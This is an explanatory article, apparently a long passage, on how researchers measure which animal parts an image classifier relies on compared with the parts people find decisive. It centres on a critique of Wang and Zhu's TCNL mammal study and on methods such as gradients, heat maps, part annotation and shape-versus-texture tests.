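# Comparing the animal parts an image classifier relies on with the parts people find decisive

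## What it means to rely on a part

An image classifier is a computer program that takes in a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "horse", "cow" or "car". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are large collections of simple arithmetic units. Their settings come from training on labelled photographs, so no programmer has to describe what a horse looks like. A good classifier is as accurate as people on ordinary photographs, but it may use different parts of the image to reach the right label. A person might recognise a horse mostly by its head, while the network's answer depends on the torso or on the grass underneath.

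To compare a classifier with people, researchers divide the animal into parts, which are named regions such as the head, torso or legs, and estimate what share of the decision to credit to each. This share is called a human decision weight for people and a network importance weight for a network. Both weights depend on the idea that a decision can "rely on" a part, which is clear enough in conversation but much less clear when the decision comes from a program doing arithmetic on pixel values.

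### From pixels to a label

AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, is convenient to study because it is small and well documented, but it is old. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, advise against using it as a default and note that another design, the vision transformer, has been taking over since 2020.

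Suppose AlexNet receives a photograph of a horse in a field. Its only input is the cropped photograph, a grid of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers. The first layer slides 96 filters over this grid, each a small block of numbers covering 11 by 11 pixels. At each position the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The totals for one filter, laid out by position, form a feature map, which records where in the picture a certain pattern occurs and how strongly. Four more layers repeat the operation, each on the feature maps of the layer before, so later filters can respond to combinations of earlier patterns. Training sets the numbers in the filters. Engineers usually call these numbers weights, but "parameters" avoids confusion with importance weights.

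A feature map need not correspond to an animal part. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested AlexNet's filters as detectors for 105 parts of animals, vehicles and other objects. Even with the best combination of filters for each part, only 34 of the 105 parts passed a rather generous threshold. The horse's torso scored 72.3 out of 100 and its ear 6.6.

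From the last feature maps the network computes a class score for every label on its list. AlexNet does so through three further layers. A simpler design, which *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) sets out in formulas, averages each feature map down to a single number *a*, multiplies it by a parameter *w* that belongs to the class, and adds up the results:

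score(horse) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

In a made-up network with only two feature maps, one responds to torso-like patches and averages 3 over the photograph, and the other responds to grass and averages 2. If the parameters for "horse" are 2 and 1, the horse score is 2×3 + 1×2 = 8. If those for "cow" are 1 and 2, the cow score is 1×3 + 2×2 = 7. A final step called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, here 73% for horse and 27% for cow, and the network returns the label with the highest probability.

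A gradient is the change in a class score per unit of change in a feature, for a very small change. In the made-up network, the gradient of the horse score with respect to the torso average is 2, so raising the average from 3 to 3.1 raises the score from 8 to 8.2. In a deeper network, one has to compute the gradient again for each photograph because the effect of a small change depends on the rest of the picture. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) took gradients with respect to single pixels to find the pixels where a small change affects the score most. *Grad-CAM* (2016) took gradients with respect to feature maps.

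A heat map overlays numbers of this kind on the photograph to show how much each location is supposed to matter to the decision. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) gave the method for the simple design: multiply each feature map by its parameter for the class and add the maps together, leaving out the averaging. The average of the combined map is exactly the class score, so the map divides the whole score among locations. But the sum of the values inside the torso's outline isn't necessarily the torso's share, because each location in a late feature map draws on a wide area of the photograph. In AlexNet's fifth layer, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues note, that area covers most of the object, so a bright spot on the torso may depend partly on the neck and legs.

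### Visible, encoded, used

"The network uses the horse's head" can mean that the head is visible, so its pixels enter the computation. It can mean that the network encodes the head, meaning that the feature maps carry enough information to tell, say, a horse's head from a cow's. Or it can mean that the decision depends on the head, so a different head would have changed the score. An importance weight is a claim about what the decision depends on, and showing that the head is visible or encoded does not establish it.

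Researchers usually test whether a network encodes a property by trying to decode it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) froze a network, showed it images and trained one extra layer to read off a property, such as shape or texture, from the network's internal values. If the extra layer beats guessing on new images, the property is encoded. This test is easy to pass. Some of their images showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter. They could decode either the large or the small letter more than 60% of the time from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, compared with 4.3% for guessing. That network had not learned any task that the letters could help with.

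To test for dependence, somebody has to intervene: change the part, keep the rest, and watch the output. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) writes the condition as

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f(O) | do(M = m₂)),

where f is the classifier, O its input and M the property in question. The "do" means that an experimenter sets the property by hand instead of waiting for it to turn up in a photograph. The classifier uses M if the inequality holds for at least one pair of values. The same work proves that a property can be decodable while the inequality holds for no pair at all. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to a parallel in the brain: experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise.

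*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) shows that a network can encode a part without relying on it. The paper uses composite images called Dominoes, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half. The network was meant to learn to classify the garment, but in training each garment always appeared with the same digit. On test images that broke this pairing, accuracy on the worst combination was 0%, because the network's decision depended only on the digit. Yet a simple statistical classifier, trained on the network's last feature maps with all four combinations equally common, distinguished coats from dresses with high accuracy. This decoding did not work well when the pairing was perfect and the bottom half showed cars and trucks, which are far harder to tell apart than digits.

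Dependence also comes in degrees. The same researchers trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures in which every waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background. With the backgrounds mixed, accuracy in the worst group was 38.4%. With a plain grey background the same network reached 94%, so it was using the bird as well. The class scores on these pictures were close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone, and when the two favoured different classes, the network tended to choose the one that matched the background. Whether the network uses the bird therefore has no good yes-or-no answer, which is why people use weights.

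### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a decision, such as a heat map or a list of weights, can be convincing without being right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing people find the explanation, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model did. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) uses a stricter wording for heat maps, in which a faithful map marks all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

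*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports an explanation that looked absurd but was faithful. The researchers used Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs, to compare a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that works from statistics of small image patches. The two were almost equally good on horses, with average precision (a detection score out of 100) of 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the older method. The network's heat maps were bright over horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest near the bottom left corner, over a copyright tag. About one fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed. Two tests showed that the classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers erased it, the classifier failed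 to recognise the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the label changed to "horse".

The opposite failure would be a program that highlighted the animal in every photograph, whatever the classifier did. People would like the results but learn nothing from them about the classifier. Some real methods come close to this. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites earlier experiments in which heat-map methods turned out to be insensitive to the model's parameters, so the maps can't be checked just by looking at them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. People have little reason to look for an error in an explanation that seems right.

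*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble the ones people marked. If a network's part weights turn out close to human ones, they are plausible by this measure, but it takes experiments on the network to determine whether they are faithful.

### Why compare a network with people

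The copyright tag is a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. A network that has learned to recognize cows by grass will miss a cow on a beach. Standard tests don't reveal this failure because their photographs come from the same source as the training photographs and share their quirks. In a toy experiment, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. The images could be sorted by shape, number of white pixels or position, so a test with the same layout could not show which rule a network had learned. A simple network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved.

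Human weights help identify what to test. If a network puts a lot of weight on something people ignore, that is worth an experiment, but it is not yet a fault. Geirhos and colleagues write that which rule is the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", and a horse's head and torso are both good evidence of a horse. Hermann and Lampinen found that when two cues predicted the label equally well, the trained network always represented one of them substantially better than the other. Uneven weights may simply reflect this tendency.

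Comparison can also check claims of transparency. If a developer says that a classifier decides by recognisable parts, researchers can measure the weights of those parts and compare them with the weights people give, as Wang and Zhu did for mammal photographs in a small 2022 study.

Vision scientists, by contrast, want to know whether networks can serve as models of human sight, and equal accuracy is not enough to show that. Wichmann and Geirhos review a comparison of 52 networks with 90 human observers on distorted images. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came near human accuracy, but even the best agreed with people about which images were hard only about half as well as people agreed with each other. In another experiment, people and networks classified pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People almost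 always went by the shape, while networks trained on the usual photographs tended to go by the surface. Wichmann and Geirhos describe their assessment as a snapshot, and newer networks had already begun to rely more on shape.

### What a weight is relative to

An importance weight is a share of the decision, so it depends on what else is listed. If we divide the Fisher vector classifier's decision among only the head, torso and legs, the three weights will add up to one even though the copyright tag is left out. The weights also depend on where one part ends and the next begins. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had annotators name whatever the filters responded to, and for several animals the annotators gave "belly" or "back" where the official annotation had a single "torso".

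The set of classes matters just as much. In the made-up network, grass adds 2 to the horse score but 4 to the cow score, so covering the grass raises the probability of "horse" from 73% to 95%. If the only other class were "car", and grass did not affect its score, the same grass would make "horse" more probable. Real class lists differ in this way. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that Pascal VOC has one class "horse", while the larger ImageNet collection has "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse) and "zebra". Stripes presumably matter more on the second list. A part's weight also varies between animals. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out the torso, scores fell sharply for horses and cows but much less for cats and dogs, perhaps because people photograph their pets close up.

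How much a network appears to rely on a part also depends on the measuring method. Hu and colleagues treat the choice of method as part of the evidence for any claim about a network's insides, and the made-up network shows why. Its gradients for torso and grass are 2 and 1, which would give the torso two thirds of the weight. The amounts that torso and grass add to the score are 6 and 2, which would give it three quarters. Both calculations are correct, but the gradient describes what a small change would do, while the sum describes how the present score came about. In real networks the gap can be much wider. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied networks trained to play Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball and does best by digging a tunnel through it. Heat maps that divide up the network's output showed the tunnel gaining importance as training went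 on, but gradient maps of the same networks gave it no weight.

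## The mammal study that set human weights beside a network's

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *TCNL*, compared the weights that people and a neural network gave to a mammal's head, torso, legs and overall shape. People gave the head far more weight than anything else. The network gave the most weight to shape and weighted the other three almost equally. The comparison is a small part of the paper. Wang and Zhu mainly wanted to build a classifier whose inner workings people could follow, and they used the weights as one of several checks on it.

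Wang and Zhu argue that methods such as Grad-CAM, which explain a network after training, leave it as hard to understand as before, so they changed the network's design. Their design, TCNL (Transparent and Controllable Network Learning), resembles the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts whether named concepts are present in the image and then chooses a label from those predictions. TCNL replaces those predictions with a block of numbers for each concept, called a concept feature, which is trained to carry information about the concept.

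### The photographs and the participants

Wang and Zhu collected 500 photographs each of cats, dogs, cows, horses and pandas, some from existing collections and some from the internet. They added 10,000 concept images to these 2,500 photographs (four per photograph, one each for head, torso, leg and shape). Annotators marked the head, torso and leg pixel by pixel.

The shape images came from the Laplacian operator, a standard edge-finding formula. A common version multiplies each pixel's value by four and subtracts the values of its four neighbours. In an even patch where every pixel is 100, the result is 400 − 400 = 0. If one neighbour is 20, the result is 400 − 320 = 80, so edges stand out and flat areas vanish. The shape concept is therefore an edge drawing of the whole animal, and it overlaps the head, torso and legs. It also includes edges inside the animal's outline, such as the border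 between a panda's black and white fur.

In a study, 79 participants defined and selected concepts for the mammals and for a second task, in which the network had to tell bedrooms, living rooms, stores and theatres apart. Choosing concepts for the rooms was difficult because a concept such as "bed" may never occur in a theatre. The participants therefore had to look for concepts that appeared in most of the images, and they settled on bed, sofa, shelf and seat. Wang and Zhu assembled 2,000 photographs and 8,000 concept images for this task.

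All five mammals share the same four concepts, so people could rank the concepts by importance once for all five. Wang and Zhu converted the rankings into scores, which are the human decision weights. These weights reflect what people believe matters when they recognise a mammal, which may not be what their recognition depends on. There was no such ranking for the rooms, so the comparison of weights covers only the mammals.

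### From photograph to label

TCNL is a way of rearranging an existing network, and Wang and Zhu tried it on three: AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. Suppose the rearranged network receives a photograph of a horse. The photograph first passes through the shallow feature extractor, a few convolutional and pooling layers that pick up simple properties such as colour and texture. (A pooling layer shrinks a feature map by replacing each small patch with a single number.)

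The result then goes to four concept feature extractors, which sit side by side and consist of deeper convolutional layers. If I is the photograph, the head feature is

x_head = f_head(f_shallow(I)),

and the other three features have the same form. Each extractor receives the same input, which covers the whole photograph. Nothing in the wiring stops the head extractor from picking up information about the legs. It is a "head" extractor only because of how training shapes it.

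The network then joins the four features end to end and passes them to the classifier, which returns a label. It also passes each feature to a concept mapper, a set of layers that expand the feature into an image. The mapper should turn the head feature into an image of the horse's head. The last component, the discriminator, is meant to compare these images with the original concept images.

The mapper and the discriminator play no part in choosing the label, so deleting both after training would not change how the network classifies any photograph. A good drawing of the head shows that the head feature encodes the head, but the classifier could still largely ignore that feature.

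### What each loss trains

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. TCNL adds up three of them:

Loss = λ · Loss_gan + μ · Loss_similarity + η · Loss_classification

The multipliers λ, μ and η set how much each loss counts. Wang and Zhu do not give their values.

The similarity loss is the squared difference between a drawing and the original concept image at each pixel, averaged over the image. A drawing that is off by 10 at every pixel has a loss of 100. This loss trains the concept extractors and the mapper.

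The GAN loss takes its name from generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. Wang and Zhu write it as

Loss_gan = E[log D(ĉ)] + E[log(1 − D(c, ĉ))],

where c is the original concept image, ĉ is the drawing, D is the discriminator's output and E stands for an average. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this number, which makes it better at telling drawings from originals, and adjusts the concept extractors and the mapper to lower it. The formula is a little odd, because D receives one image in the first term and two in the second, and Wang and Zhu do not explain why.

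The classification loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives "horse" a probability of 73% for a picture of a horse, the loss is about 0.31, and at 100% it would be zero. This loss trains the shallow extractor, the concept extractors and the classifier.

All three losses shape the concept extractors, but only the classification loss trains the classifier. None of the three includes the human ranking, so training could weight the classifier's four features in whatever proportions produced the right labels.

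### Do the features hold their parts?

Interpreting the weight of the "head" feature requires some evidence that the feature is about the head. Wang and Zhu offer two kinds.

One measure is the proportion of neurons, the individual units of a layer, that are concept-related. For the head, Wang and Zhu feed the network a full photograph and record the activation, or output, of every neuron in the last layer of the head extractor. Then they remove the head from the photograph and record the activations again. A neuron counts as concept-related if its activation falls by more than the layer's average. For the mammals, all three networks scored higher with TCNL than in their ordinary form on every concept. For the rooms, VGG and AlexNet did too, but ResNet with TCNL scored below the ordinary ResNet on shelf and seat. Wang and Zhu suspect that the classification loss interfered with learning these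 concepts.

This measure reflects how widely a response is spread over a layer, but little about its size. Suppose a layer has ten neurons. If removing the head lowers one neuron by 10 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average fall is 1, and 10% of the neurons count as concept-related. If it lowers five neurons by 0.2 each, the average fall is 0.1 and the score is 50%. The second score is five times as high, although the total response to the head is only a tenth as large. It is also unclear how the measure applies to an ordinary network, which has no head extractor, because Wang and Zhu's description does not specify which layer they used instead. Nor is it obvious how anyone would remove an animal's shape from a photograph.

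The other evidence comes from the drawings, though a powerful mapper might produce good drawings from almost any feature. To address this, Wang and Zhu trained two versions of VGG-11, a VGG network with eleven main layers. One was the complete TCNL. The other lacked only the concept constraint, the part of the training that pushes the concept extractors to encode their concepts. The table gives the mean squared error of the drawings, where lower is better, and their structural similarity to the originals, where higher is better. Structural similarity takes account of brightness, contrast and structure.

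| VGG-11 | Head | Torso | Leg | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with concept constraint | 54.82 | 48.03 | 26.47 | 205.06 |
| Error without it | 222.67 | 113.50 | 95.07 | 357.95 |
| Similarity with concept constraint | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Similarity without it | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

The constraint cut the head's error to about a quarter of its former value and the torso's to less than half. This is decent evidence that the constraint puts information about each part into the matching feature. But the similarity scores changed much less. Even without the constraint, the mapper could draw the head with a similarity of 0.90, so the unconstrained feature already held much information about the head. With or without the constraint, the drawings don't show what else a feature holds. The head feature might support an excellent drawing of the head and also carry information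 about the torso, which the classifier could use.

Shape was by far the hardest concept to draw. ResNet-50, a deeper network, showed the same pattern, with errors of 44.44 for the head, 36.52 for the torso, 31.34 for the leg and 276.49 for shape. The high error for shape may only mean that thin lines are difficult to reproduce. Still, the content of the shape feature is the least certain, which is unfortunate because it received the largest weight.

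### Accuracy

Networks designed to be understandable sometimes classify less well, so Wang and Zhu also compared accuracy. On the mammals, TCNL raised it for all three networks, from 0.68 to 0.82 for VGG-11, from 0.76 to 0.82 for AlexNet and from 0.70 to 0.74 for ResNet-50. Random guessing would give 0.20. On the rooms, AlexNet improved from 0.78 to 0.83, but VGG-11 fell from 0.82 to 0.80 and ResNet-50 from 0.80 to 0.75.

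Wang and Zhu conclude, reasonably, that TCNL keeps most of a network's ability to classify. The reason VGG-11 gained 14 points on the mammals is less clear. The TCNL version was trained with four concept images per photograph, which the ordinary version did not have, and its structure was different. The accuracy of the VGG-11 without the concept constraint could have helped separate these causes, but Wang and Zhu report only that network's drawings.

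They also do not state how they split the photographs between training and testing. If they kept a fifth of the mammal photographs for testing, the test set would have 500 pictures, and ResNet-50's four-point gain would amount to 20 of them. VGG-11's gain would be 70 pictures, which is much harder to attribute to chance. With a smaller test set, both gains would be less reliable.

### The two sets of weights

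For the network importance weights, Wang and Zhu took the gradient that reaches each concept feature when one works backwards from the network's decision. They cite Grad-CAM for the method, though other ways of measuring importance can give a different answer. These are the results for VGG with TCNL, next to the human scores:

| | Head | Torso | Leg | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with TCNL | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
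| People | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The weights in each row add up to one. People ranked the head first, then the torso, shape and legs. Their weight for the head was twice the network's, and their weight for shape was just over half the network's. The torso had the same weight in both.

Wang and Zhu attribute the disagreement to how they trained the network. The concept constraints act only on feature extraction, and the classifier is trained only to classify well. This, they write, "may cause the difference in concept weights". The explanation fits the design, but no experiment in the paper tests it. A test would need a second network that differed only in how its classifier was trained. The explanation is also incomplete, because it accounts for why the classifier's weights could differ from people's but not for why they favoured shape rather than, say, the torso.

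The paper omits several details needed to interpret the table. Wang and Zhu do not explain how they turned people's rankings into scores. The head's 0.44 can't come from the most obvious scheme, which gives four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last, because even a concept that everyone ranked first would get only four points out of ten, or 0.40. The 0.44 could be the share of people who put the head first, in which case more than half put something else first. It could equally come from a scheme that gives nothing for last place, in which case the head must have been near the top of most lists.

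The number of people who did the ranking is also uncertain. The 79 participants defined and selected the concepts, but Wang and Zhu write only that they invited "people" to sort them. These may well have been the same 79 participants.

Wang and Zhu do not describe how they combined many gradients into each of the network's weights. A concept feature is a block of many numbers, each with its own gradient. Grad-CAM averages the gradients within a feature map to get one weight per map, but a concept feature generally contains many maps, so a further step must have combined them. The choice of step can change the result a great deal. If two maps have gradients of +2 and −2, their plain average is 0, but the average of their absolute values is 2. Gradients also differ between photographs and between class scores, and Wang and Zhu do not describe how they pooled these either. The weight of 0.33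 for shape could be typical of all five animals, or it could combine a very high weight for pandas with ordinary weights for the rest.

Neither row includes a measure of spread. The human head weight of 0.44 could therefore reflect broad agreement or an average of two groups with opposite views. For the network, we can't tell whether another training run from a different random starting point would produce the same order. The differences between 0.22, 0.22 and 0.23 are surely too small to interpret. Shape's lead is larger, but it rests on one set of figures for one network. Wang and Zhu also trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 with TCNL but give no concept weights for either.

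### A result from 2022

Wang and Zhu posted the first version of the paper in October 2022 and revised it twice that November. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it in the proceedings of ICCIP 2023, a conference on communication and information processing. The networks, AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, were already old by then, dating from between 2012 and 2016. The training set was also tiny compared with the millions of images used to train larger networks. The table is best read as a measurement of one small network on five kinds of animal.

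TCNL needs a set of concept images for every photograph. Wang and Zhu consider these easy to obtain through annotation, but *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (Liu, 2025) describes having to annotate every concept precisely as a serious limit on networks that predict concepts. Recent networks of this kind reduce that need with CLIP, a model trained to place images and text in a common space, so that a written word such as "head" can replace some of the annotation. Researchers have also since begun to intervene in the decision itself, which TCNL left to the classifier. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, 2025) approximates an existing network with a concept bottleneck model, uses gradients to find harmful concepts, and removes or replaces them.

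## Choosing and marking the parts

The participants in the mammal study chose head, torso, leg and shape before anyone measured a weight, which limited what the comparison could find. The table of weights has no entry for the tail, for example, so it can't show whether people or the network relied on the tail. Anyone planning a similar comparison first has to decide which parts to list and how to mark them in the photographs.

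### Outlines, boxes and points

Marking parts by hand is slow, so it often makes sense to start from photographs that are already marked. *Detect What You Can* (Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2014) introduced PASCAL-Part, which added body parts to the Pascal VOC photographs in order to train a program that finds animals. *PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of the same name, made by marking parts in photographs from ImageNet. CUB-200-2011 is a collection of bird photographs for telling similar species apart.

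| | PASCAL-Part | PartImageNet | CUB-200-2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses, sheep | Four-legged animals, bipeds, birds, fish, snakes, other reptiles | 200 species of bird |
| Example of a part list | Cow: head, muzzle, torso, legs, tail and others | Any four-legged animal: head, body, foot, tail | 15 places, such as beak, belly and tail |
| Marking | Outlines, with boxes around them | Outlines | Points |
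| Images | About 10,000, including vehicles and other objects | About 24,000, including vehicles and bottles | About 12,000 |

Outlines are the most useful for measuring weights, because they let a researcher cover the pixels of the head and nothing else. A box also includes whatever lies in its corners. If a leg 10 pixels wide runs diagonally across a square box with sides of 60 pixels, the leg is about 85 pixels long and fills roughly 850 of the box's 3,600 pixels. About three quarters of the box is then something other than leg, such as grass or belly. A point has no area, so a researcher who has only a point marking a bird's belly has to decide how much of the bird to cover.

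Even outlining a part requires judgement. He and colleagues thought no written rule for the boundary between head and body would keep all annotators consistent, so they gave each group of animals to one team, whose members could consult each other. They also counted horns as part of the head, so the head weight of a horned mammal would include its horns. A horse's neck is hard to assign to either head or body, and it is large enough that the choice can change the result.

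### What makes a list usable

The parts on a list should not overlap. If "head" and "ear" are both listed, the ear's pixels count twice, so the two weights can't be added together. The parts should also together cover the whole animal, because leaving one out inflates the shares of the others.

Each part has to be visible often enough to measure. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues prepared PASCAL-Part for their experiments, they dropped parts that averaged 15 pixels or less in width and height, and parts with too few training examples. For PartImageNet, He and colleagues instead asked annotators to mark every part they could make out, however small. Still, 22% of the PartImageNet photographs have only one or two marked parts. Some of these show snakes or bottles, for which the dataset lists only two parts, but many of the others presumably show an object that is partly out of view. If legs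 are visible in half the photographs and heads in nearly all of them, the average leg weight and the average head weight come from different sets of photographs.

The last rule is to keep the list at one level of detail. In Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' tests, blacking out a part tended to lower the class score more when the part was larger relative to the object, with a correlation of 0.87. An eye listed beside a torso will therefore tend to look unimportant partly because it is small. Researchers can correct for size later, but they can't recover detail the list left out.

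The weight given to each part depends on how finely the animal is divided, even when the image and the network stay the same. Suppose covering a cat's head lowers the network's score by 6, covering the torso lowers it by 3 and covering the legs lowers it by 1. The head's weight, its share of the total fall, is 6/10, or 0.60. If we divide the head into eyes, ears and muzzle, covering one of these leaves the other two in view, so the score might fall by only 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The five falls then add up to 7, and the three pieces of the head together get 3/7, or 0.43. The torso also gets 0.43, which makes it the heaviest single part.

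With people's ratings, the head's share can move the other way. Someone who rates the head 5, the torso 4 and the legs 3 gives the head 5/12 of the total, or 0.42. The same person may well rate the eyes, ears and muzzle 4 each on the finer list, which raises the head's share to 12/19, or 0.63. The network then appears to rely on the head more than this person does if the coarse list is used, and less if the fine list is used.

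A part can also be too coarse for the network. Several animal torsos passed Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' detection test on AlexNet's filters, but four of them matched none of the names that annotators gave to what the filters responded to. The annotators named a filter only if at least seven of the ten images that activated it most strongly showed the same thing. They wrote "belly" for birds, cows, horses and sheep, and "back" for cats.

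The two results are compatible because the detection test moved and resized each filter's region to fit the official part, so a filter that responds to bellies could still score well as a torso detector. The naming test used two annotators and one old network, but it is still a reason to be careful with a torso weight, which could come almost entirely from the belly. Replacing "torso" with "back" and "belly" would also be a problem, since no visible line divides them and few people would mention the belly when asked how they recognise a horse. It is probably best to keep "torso" for the comparison with people and to measure back and belly separately in the network.

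### What an edge drawing contains

The mammal list breaks the rule against overlap. Its fourth entry, shape, is the edge drawing that Wang and Zhu made of the whole animal with the Laplacian operator. Written as a formula, the common version of the operator gives a pixel with brightness p the value

L = 4p − (up + down + left + right),

where the words stand for the brightness of its four neighbours. Apart from the sign, this approximates the sum of the second derivatives of brightness across and down the image. It responds to sudden changes and ignores steady ones.

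The grid below shows three rows of pixels from an imaginary photograph of a panda. The grass has a brightness of 60, the white fur 100 and the black fur 20. The last line gives L for the middle row, except at the two ends, where a neighbour is missing.

| | Grass | Grass | Grass | White | White | White | Black | Black | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
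| Middle row | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bottom row | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| L, middle row | | 0 | −40 | 40 | 0 | 80 | −80 | 0 | |

For the first white pixel, L is 400 − (100 + 100 + 60 + 100) = 40. The panda's outline, where grass meets white fur, produces values of magnitude 40. The border between white and black fur produces 80, so a marking inside the animal comes out twice as strong as the outline. Stripes, spots and coarse hair are also full of sudden changes, so much of what people would call texture ends up in the "shape" image. Soft shading, which helps make a body look round, mostly vanishes, because L for the middle pixel is zero when brightness rises steadily from 10 to 20 to 30 across the image.

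### A weight on shape beside a weight on head

Suppose that head, torso and legs each supply a third of a decision, and that half of each third comes from edges and half from the surface between them. Edges then supply half of the decision. Listing them as a fourth item, shape, counts them twice, so the shares add up to 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2, or 1.5. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.22, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.33, almost exactly the network's weights in the mammal study, even though this hypothetical decision favours no part and depends equally on edges and surfaces. The match may be a coincidence, because Wang and Zhu took gradients at four separate features and did not count edges twice. But because shape overlaps the other items on the list, its larger weight is weak evidence about what the network relies on.

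The weight people give a part is no easier to interpret. A participant who ranks the head first may be thinking of its shape. Participants may also take "shape" to mean an animal's general build, which an edge drawing of a panda's markings does not show.

An entry for the whole animal makes more sense if it stands for something that no single part contains, such as how the parts are arranged. Chen and colleagues built their animal finder this way, with separate templates for the whole animal, head, torso and legs. The program can switch off any template it can't match, so it may find a curled-up cat by its head and a distant cow by its overall form. Removing the whole-animal template lowered the average detection score over six animals from 32.3 to 27.3 out of 100, so that template added something beyond the parts. But these scores measure how well the program finds animals, so they don't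 show how much each part contributes to a decision.

For part weights, the cleaner solution is to take shape off the list and test it in a separate experiment.

### Setting shape against texture

The best-known experiment of this kind is the one with the cat in elephant skin. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. For the repainted cat, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%, "indri" (a lemur) 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%, which left almost nothing for any kind of cat. The full test set has 1,280 such images. The usual score is

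shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of images that the network labels by their shape and N_texture the number that it labels by their texture. All other answers drop out. The score for people is about 96%.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled silhouettes with the surface of another object, such as a camel with zebra stripes. They showed 40 of these images to VGG-19, which gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of 20 animals. The set is small, and the network rarely ranked either label first. In a later experiment, they disrupted the overall shape of objects but kept the local features. People's accuracy dropped to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the local contour was changed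 instead, the networks failed to classify the objects, but people still recognized them easily.

Another approach builds the separation into the network. Ge, Xiao and colleagues, in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, cut the object out of its background and sent three versions of it through separate networks. The shape version was an estimate of depth at each point inside the object's outline, the texture version was four grey patches from inside the object, and the colour version was a scrambled image that kept the colours but destroyed the forms. A final module combined the three streams, and the researchers used gradients to calculate each stream's contribution. Unlike the Laplacian drawing, the depth image leaves out fur markings, so this version of shape overlaps much less with texture.

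Ge and colleagues assembled three groups of classes, one that they expected people to recognise mainly by shape, one by texture and one by colour. They also asked 109 participants to name objects from one version at a time.

| Group of classes | Network's contributions (shape / texture / colour) | People's accuracy (shape / texture / colour) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for shape | 47% / 34% / 19% | 90.0% / 49.0% / 16.8% |
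| Chosen for texture | 5% / 65% / 30% | 33.1% / 40.0% / 11.1% |
| Chosen for colour | 11% / 19% / 70% | 32.3% / 19.7% / 46.5% |

People and the network had the same leading feature in every group. This agreement deserves less weight because the researchers chose the classes to produce it and compared accuracies with shares of a decision, which are different measures. The table does show, however, that reliance on shape varies with the classes. For the CUB birds, colour contributed 58%, and shape and texture contributed 21% each.

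### Do networks really go by texture?

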